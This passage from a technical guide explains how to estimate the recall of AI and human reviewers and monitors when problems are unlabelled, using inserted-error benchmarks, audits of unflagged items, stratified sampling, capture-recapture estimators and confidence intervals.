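### Recall depends on which errors evaluators insert

Nguyen and colleagues inserted four types of error and reported recall for each. The table shows results for three ways of reviewing 24 of their papers. The first gives GPT-5.5 the whole paper in a single prompt. The second, OpenAIReview, is an open-source tool that uses GPT-5.5 to check one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the paper. The third, Reviewer3, is a commercial product.

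| Type of inserted error | Single prompt | OpenAIReview | Reviewer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed experiment or analysis | 67.0% | 85.2% | 35.4% |
| False claim | 67.0% | 83.3% | 28.1% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Small change to a formula | 45.8% | 47.3% | 18.8% |
| All types | 59.8% | 71.6% | 26.5% |

The overall figure depends on the mix of errors. If w<sub>t</sub> is the share of errors that are of type t, and r<sub>t</sub> is the recall on that type, then

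overall recall = Σ w<sub>t</sub>r<sub>t</sub>

Formula changes made up just under a third of the errors in the full benchmark. If they had made up two thirds, OpenAIReview's overall recall would have been about 59% instead of 71.6%. If evaluators report recall for each error type, readers can estimate overall recall for the mix of errors they expect in their own work.

An error type can vary in difficulty between tests. Bianchi and colleagues' checker caught mathematical mistakes most often, while formula changes were the hardest type for OpenAIReview. The two teams used different models and wrote their errors differently.

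Reviewer3's low recall partly reflects its design. It gives a small set of high-priority comments, but the benchmark inserted a median of 46 errors per paper, spread over several copies. A tool that picks out the most important problems will miss many of these errors no matter how well it understands the paper.

Nguyen's team also warns that errors written by a language model may be easy for other language models to notice. If so, a monitor's recall on these errors could overstate its recall on the errors that matter to experts.

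A monitor's instructions can also help it find some kinds of error more than others. Alharbi tested two older models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, which together found 12.1% of the inserted errors when asked for an ordinary review. Also telling them to check the abstract's numbers against the results, and claims about figures against the images, raised this to 22.2%. Many of the inserted errors were of these kinds, so the instruction might help less with others. With the ordinary prompt and no figures, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims, but neither model caught any statement that reversed the direction of a trend.

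Some problems are hard to insert. Nguyen and colleagues also compared human and AI reviews of 70 real papers with no inserted errors. On average, humans and at least one of three AI systems both commented on 7.2 paragraphs per paper. Only humans commented on another 9.0, and only AI systems on another 14.7. The shared paragraphs were about 23% of all paragraphs that received comments, and the AI systems commented on 44% of the paragraphs that humans had commented on.

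Agreement on actual problems was probably lower still. In one case, a human asked how efficient a method was, while the AI comment on the same paragraph corrected its grammar. Overlap between reviewers can help estimate how many problems all of them missed, but only if evaluators match comments by the problem they raise.

Humans wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as doubts about its novelty. An evaluator cannot make a paper unoriginal by editing one sentence, so recall on inserted errors does not measure how well a monitor would notice that kind of weakness.

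## Estimating the problems that nobody labelled

Tests with known errors do not measure how many problems a monitor misses in ordinary use, but evaluators can estimate that number by reading a random sample of the items the monitor did not flag. They can also label every problem in a few randomly chosen items, or use the overlap between the problems that independent reviewers find.

### Auditing the unflagged items

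Suppose an AI assistant produces 100,000 outputs, each with at most one problem. A monitor flags 2,000 of them, and people check every flag and confirm 1,200 problems. Evaluators then draw 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged outputs at random, read them carefully and find five problems.

| | Outputs | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 1,200 (counted) |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | about 490 (0.5% of 98,000) |
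| Total | 100,000 | about 1,690 |

Estimated recall is 1,200/1,690, or 71%.

This figure is imprecise because the evaluators found only five problems. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged outputs with a problem runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. The monitor could therefore have missed between 159 and 1,140 problems, which puts recall between about 51% and 88%. If the evaluators read 10,000 outputs and found 50 problems, the range for recall would narrow to 65% to 77%.

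Even if an audit finds no problems, the monitor may have missed some. By the "rule of three", if n randomly chosen items contain no problems, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). If an audit of 1,000 outputs finds none, there could still be up to 294 missed problems, and recall could be as low as 80%.

Each problem found in this audit stands for 98 outputs, so a second person should confirm it. An auditor who wrongly marked one clean output in 200 as a problem would roughly double the estimated number of misses.

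Checking only the flags takes less work, but it can make a monitor that misses many problems look accurate. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a small language model to pick out the remote jobs among 35,618 LinkedIn postings. About 95% of its flags were right, judging by the text of the postings. But employers had marked 4,787 postings as remote in a separate field, and the model missed 2,637 of those, for a recall of 45%.

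The two percentages use different references, and the second is a harsh test because only about 27% of the missed postings mentioned in their text that the job was remote. If only those postings count as misses, recall is about 77%, or lower if employers also forgot to mark some remote jobs that the model missed. Evaluators therefore have to decide before an audit whether to count problems that the monitor had no evidence of.

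### Recall and the error rate among unflagged items

The audit directly measures the residual error rate, the share of unflagged items that have a problem. In the example it is 0.5%, which sounds reassuring for a monitor that misses 29% of problems. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give the exact relation between the two figures. If π is the share of all items that have a problem, R is recall and b is the share of items that the monitor flags for review, then

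residual error rate = π × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

In the example, this is 1.69% × 0.29 / 0.98, or 0.5%. Solving for recall gives

R = 1 − residual error rate × (1 − b) / π

A low residual error rate can mean that the monitor is good or that problems are rare. Without any monitor, 98.3% of the outputs in the example would still be clean. Farahat's postings show how misleading the residual rate can be. The table compares two of ten equal-sized groups, using the employers' field as the reference.

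| | Group where remote jobs are rarest | Group where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Remote postings | 60 | 1,403 |
| Missed by the model | 44 | 743 |
| Recall | 27% | 47% |
| Residual error rate | 1.2% | 26% |

The model has the lower recall in the group with the far lower residual error rate.

Gulati and Wunder conclude that evaluators should compare two monitors' residual error rates only on the same items. They also point out that once π and b are known, recall and the residual error rate contain the same information, so reporting both provides only one piece of evidence.

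In their own study, language models score their own answers to maths problems so that people can review the least certain ones. A fixed review budget limits recall, however good the scores are. If 20% of answers are wrong and people review 5% of all answers, they can catch at most a quarter of the errors.

The review budget also affects which score looks better. For one model, ROC AUC could not distinguish between two ways of scoring the answers, but when 5% of answers were reviewed, one caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than the other. Gulati and Wunder show that ROC AUC reflects recall averaged over every possible budget, including those nobody would fund. If 10% of the answers were wrong, the extra 9.3 points of recall would lower the error rate after review by about one percentage point.

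### Reading more where misses are likely

Most of the outputs in a simple random audit are clean. Evaluators can get more from the same amount of reading by dividing the unflagged items into groups, or strata, and sampling some more heavily than others. If stratum s has N<sub>s</sub> items and auditors find x<sub>s</sub> problems in the n<sub>s</sub> they read, then

estimated misses = Σ N<sub>s</sub> × x<sub>s</sub> / n<sub>s</sub>

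Suppose 8,000 of the 98,000 unflagged outputs scored just below the monitor's threshold, and these contain 400 of the 490 missed problems. The other 90,000 contain 90. The most efficient split, known as Neyman allocation, gives each stratum a share of the reading proportional to N<sub>s</sub> × √(p<sub>s</sub>(1 − p<sub>s</sub>)), where N<sub>s</sub> is the number of outputs in the stratum and p<sub>s</sub> is the share of them with a problem. Here, auditors would read 380 outputs from the small stratum and 620 from the large one. The standard error of the estimated number of misses would be 145, compared with 219 for a simple random sample of 1,000 outputs. A simple random sample would need about 2,270 outputs to be as precise.

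Evaluators do not know p<sub>s</sub> in advance, so Farahat recommends a pilot of 150 to 300 items drawn from every stratum, followed by a second round that uses the pilot's results. If the pilot finds no errors in a stratum, Farahat sets the assumed error rate there to 3/n instead of zero. With a rate of zero, the formula would assign no more readers to that stratum, although its error rate is still unknown.

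The largest stratum is usually still the main source of uncertainty. In the example, the 620 low-scoring outputs would probably contain one problem or none, and each problem found there would count as 145 in the estimate. If auditors found the expected 19 problems in the small stratum, estimated recall would be 75% if they found none in the large stratum and 69% if they found one. In Farahat's audit, one reading could represent 300 postings.

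The readers in that audit did not know whether the model had flagged a posting or which stratum it came from. Evaluators of a monitor should hide the same information from their auditors, who may read an output less carefully if they know the monitor passed it.

### Labelling everything in a few items

If an item can contain several problems, evaluators can draw a random sample of all items and label every problem in each one. Auditing only the unflagged items would overlook any problems that the monitor missed in flagged items.

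*ABCD-LINK* (Basch, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2025) evaluates software that links related sentences in two documents, such as a comment in a peer review and the sentence it criticises in the paper. In the main study, annotators judged only the links that the software suggested, plus a few random ones. All other links stayed unlabelled, so the study could not measure recall. The team therefore labelled every link in about 10% of two datasets, which gave 102 links between reviews and papers and 80 between news articles.

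| Share of all links found | Peer reviews | News |
|---|---|---|
| Search model alone | 28% | 57% |
| Search model and language model combined | 59% | 77% |
| Found by both methods | 26% | 54% |

The combined method found far more of the links in the news articles than in the peer reviews, but this difference was not visible in the main study. There, annotators accepted 56% of the links that only the combined method suggested for peer reviews and 57% of those for news.

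The recall figures are rough. Each dataset had 20 pairs of documents, so 10% is about two pairs. If the 102 links were independent, the 59% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because links in the same review tend to be similarly easy or hard to find. To calculate an interval for this kind of sample, evaluators should resample whole items, not single problems. For the same labelling effort, many short items usually give a more precise estimate than a few long ones.

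Even this kind of labelling finds only what the annotators notice.

### Counting from the overlap between reviewers

Capture-recapture began as a way to count animals. Biologists catch some, mark and release them, and later count how many marked animals are in a second catch. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) recounts that the mathematician George Pólya suggested the same calculation for two proofreaders. The review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, dates the method's introduction to software inspection to 1992. In an inspection, several people read the same document and list its defects, and the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many defects remain.

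Suppose two people independently review a long AI-written report. The first finds n<sub>1</sub> = 30 problems, the second finds n<sub>2</sub> = 24, and m = 12 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found half of the second reviewer's problems. If those 24 are a fair sample of all the problems, the first reviewer found half of the total, which must be 60. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator:

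N = n<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>2</sub> / m = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

The first reviewer's estimated recall is m/n<sub>2</sub>, or 50%, and the second's is m/n<sub>1</sub>, or 40%. Together they found 42 different problems, which leaves about 18 that neither found.

The formula tends to overshoot in small samples, and it fails when the lists have nothing in common. Chapman's version corrects both faults:

N = (n<sub>1</sub> + 1)(n<sub>2</sub> + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 58.6

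The estimate's standard error is 8.4, so the 95% interval runs from about 42 to 75 problems, and the first reviewer's recall could be from 40% to 71%. At the lower end of the interval for the number of problems, the two reviewers would already have found every problem. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, observe that most research on the method gave only a single estimate and argue that intervals are more informative.

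The estimate also depends on how evaluators match the flags and whether the flags are correct. If evaluators missed four of the 12 matches because the reviewers had described the same problem differently, the estimated total would rise from 60 to 90. False alarms also inflate the estimate. If ten of the second reviewer's unmatched flags were wrong, removing them would lower it from 60 to 35, so evaluators have to check that the flags are correct before they count the overlap.

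### When some problems are easy for everyone

The Lincoln-Petersen estimator assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to find any problem. Suppose a report has 50 easy problems, which each reviewer finds with a probability of 80%, and 50 hard ones, which each finds with a probability of 10%. A reviewer then finds 45 problems on average, a true recall of 45%. Two reviewers both find 32.5 of the same problems on average, nearly all of them easy, so the estimated total is 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62, and the estimated recall is 72%.

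The reviewers in this example never consult each other, but the estimate is still wrong because they find the same easy problems. Nobody could detect the error from the two lists, because two reviewers who each find 72% of 62 equally difficult problems would produce the same counts.

The opposite can happen when reviewers specialise. If one checks the facts in a report and the other checks its code, they will find few of the same problems, and the estimated total will be too high.

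Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, sort the methods by what they allow to vary:

| | Defects equally easy to find | Some defects easier than others |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers equally skilled** | Model M0 | Model Mh (Chao or jackknife estimator) |
| **Reviewers differ in skill** | Model Mt (Lincoln-Petersen) | Model Mth (another estimator by Chao) |

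The methods for model Mh need more than two reviewers to be useful. They assume that if many problems were found by only one person, many others were probably found by nobody. Let D be the number of different problems found by t reviewers, f<sub>1</sub> the number found by exactly one of them and f<sub>2</sub> the number found by exactly two. With a correction for a small number of reviewers, Chao's estimator is

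N = D + [(t − 1) / t] × f<sub>1</sub>² / (2 × f<sub>2</sub>)

The simplest jackknife estimator is

N = D + [(t − 1) / t] × f<sub>1</sub>

Four reviewers like those in the example would find about 67 different problems, 15.9 of them once and 10.1 twice.

| Estimate | Total problems | One reviewer's recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln-Petersen, two reviewers | 62 | 72% |
| Chao, four reviewers | 76 | 59% |
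| Jackknife, four reviewers | 79 | 57% |
| True values | 100 | 45% |

Both newer methods do better, but their estimates still leave out most of the 33 problems that none of the four reviewers found. When problems vary in difficulty, Chao's formula is best read as a lower limit on the total.

Briand and colleagues tested the estimators on real inspections of requirements documents where the actual number of defects was known. The estimates were generally too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The team recommends the jackknife. They also tried to correct the estimates using the size of the error in earlier inspections, with little success. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, had more success with a different correction based on past experience, though they also found that the uncorrected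 method underestimates the remaining faults.

The later review by Ahrefors and colleagues found that most evaluations recommend the jackknife for model Mh, but that there were too few reports of practical use. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) later used capture-recapture to predict the total number of bugs in software that many paid testers were examining.

### Language models as the reviewers

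A study of literature screening shows why running a monitor twice is not a substitute for having two reviewers. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026), people and language models read 1,131 titles and abstracts and decided which papers might belong in a review of how people interpret each other's gaze. One person then read the full papers and confirmed that 316 were eligible.

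The study does not use capture-recapture, but its counts allow the calculation. In the table, "team" means four student assistants who each screened a different part of the records.

| Pair of reviewers | Eligible papers found by each | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, two runs | 261 and 262 | 247 | 277 |
| GPT-5.4 and team | 261 and 260 | 225 | 302 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 261 and 244 | 210 | 303 |
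| GPT-5.4 and lead reviewer | 261 and 262 | 216 | 317 |
| Lead reviewer and team | 262 and 260 | 212 | 321 |

At least 316 eligible papers exist, so the first three estimates are too low. The two GPT-5.4 runs give the worst estimate because they tend to miss the same papers. From these runs alone, an evaluator would estimate the first run's recall at 94% (247/262), when it was at most 83% (261/316). Adding a second model family improved the estimate, but it was still too low.

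The last two estimates look better but do not prove that the method works when the pair includes a human. The lead reviewer also judged the full papers, and may have been more willing to accept those they had passed in their own first screening. That would reduce the overlap with other reviewers and raise both estimates.

The exhaustive labels collected by Basch and colleagues provide a second test. The search model found 28% of the links in peer reviews, and the combined method found nearly all of those (26% of the total). Capture-recapture would estimate the combined method's recall at 26/28, or 93%, but its actual recall was 59%. For news, the estimate would be 95% instead of 77%. The overlap is large because the combined method's language model chooses among candidates from the same search model. Capture-recapture would also overestimate recall for two monitors that share a retrieval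 system or a first-stage filter.

A low overlap does not establish independence either. Nguyen and colleagues compared the paragraphs that Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and a group of cheaper models commented on when they used the same reviewing tool. Of the paragraphs that received any comment, 31.6% received comments from all three. Three independent reviewers with a recall of about 67% would overlap that much. So would three reviewers who each found 67% of the easy problems and none of the hard ones. If only 40% of the problems were easy, their true recall would be 27%.

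Some tasks seem to be hard for every model. In *FINEXAM-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 17 models answered 10,198 finance exam questions, and all 17 got the same 188 wrong. If each model had been wrong half the time and their errors had been independent, the expected number of questions that all 17 got wrong would have been less than one. Most of the 188 lacked a table or text needed for the answer, but 47 were complete. Answering questions differs from reviewing, but monitors may also all miss some of the same problems.

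### Records that every method missed

The screening study's list of 316 eligible papers is incomplete. The lead reviewer read a paper in full if at least one of four methods kept it: the lead reviewer's own screening, the team's screening, one GPT-5.4 run or one Gemini 3 run. All four methods rejected the same 209 records, and nobody checked the full text of those papers. If any of them were eligible, missing them did not lower any method's measured recall.

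A later GPT-5.4 run, which worked through the records ten at a time, kept 13 of the 209. Figalová and colleagues reread the titles and abstracts and judged that 11 clearly did not belong, but they could not rule out the other two. They therefore call their recall figures "operational", meaning that the figures apply only to the papers they could verify through this process.

A random audit would have limited how many eligible papers could have been missed. If the researchers had read a random 60 of the 209 papers in full and found none eligible, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about ten eligible papers among all 209. The lead reviewer's recall would then be at least 80%, compared with the measured 83%. The audit would not have required assuming anything about whether the four methods err independently.

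It would not cover every gap. The researchers could not obtain 63 papers that had gone forward. If these were eligible as often as the rest, about 23 of them would qualify. The lead reviewer had also discarded 4,160 records by title alone before the comparison began, and the study did not test how many of those were eligible.

### Small samples and uneven recall

Recall measured on a list of known problems also has a margin of error, which depends on the number of problems rather than the number of items. A test on 10,000 outputs that contain 23 problems estimates recall from only 23 cases.

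If a monitor catches all 23, the usual formula for a margin of error gives zero, which is plainly wrong. The Wilson interval handles this case better. Its lower limit for a perfect score on n problems at 95% confidence is

n / (n + 1.96²)

If a monitor catches all 23 problems, the lower limit on its recall is 85.7%, so it could still miss one problem in seven. If it catches 20 of the 23, its measured recall is 87%, with an interval from 68% to 95%. Even when a monitor catches every problem, evaluators need 73 problems to support a claim of at least 95% recall, and 381 for a claim of at least 99%.

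These intervals cover only sampling error. They are based on the assumption that the known problems are a random sample of the problems the monitor will face, so they do not include errors caused by missing labels or by an unrepresentative test.

Dividing the problems into subgroups makes each sample smaller. If 80% of the unflagged outputs in the first example are in English, and the audit of 1,000 follows the same proportions, only 200 of the audited outputs are in other languages.

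| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught | 1,000 | 200 |
| Unflagged outputs | 78,400 | 19,600 |
| Problems found in the audit | 2 in 800 | 3 in 200 |
| Estimated misses | 196 | 294 |
| Estimated recall | 84% | 40% |
| 95% interval | 59% to 98% | 19% to 77% |

The monitor may miss most problems outside English, even though its overall recall is 71%. But the intervals overlap and the audit found only five problems, so it cannot establish whether this is true. An evaluator who cares about the difference should treat the two language groups as strata and read enough outputs in each. If the problem rates found in this audit are right, reading 500 outputs from each group, instead of 800 in English and 200 in other languages, would also make the overall estimate slightly more precise, because missed problems are more common outside English.

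Farahat had enough labelled postings to measure such differences reliably. The model's recall fell from 55% for the shortest fifth of remote postings to 37% for the longest fifth. It tended to catch postings that mentioned remote work near the top of a short text and to miss those that mentioned it once in a long text. A monitor that reads long answers or transcripts could have the same weakness, and an average over mostly short items would hide it.

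Uneven recall also distorts conclusions drawn from the flags. Long postings tended to advertise better-paid jobs, so the remote jobs that the model missed paid more than those it caught. When Farahat used the model's labels to estimate how much more remote jobs pay, the result was nearly 40% too low. About two thirds of that error came from which jobs the model missed, and the rest from how many it missed. Labelling more postings with the same model would not have corrected the error.
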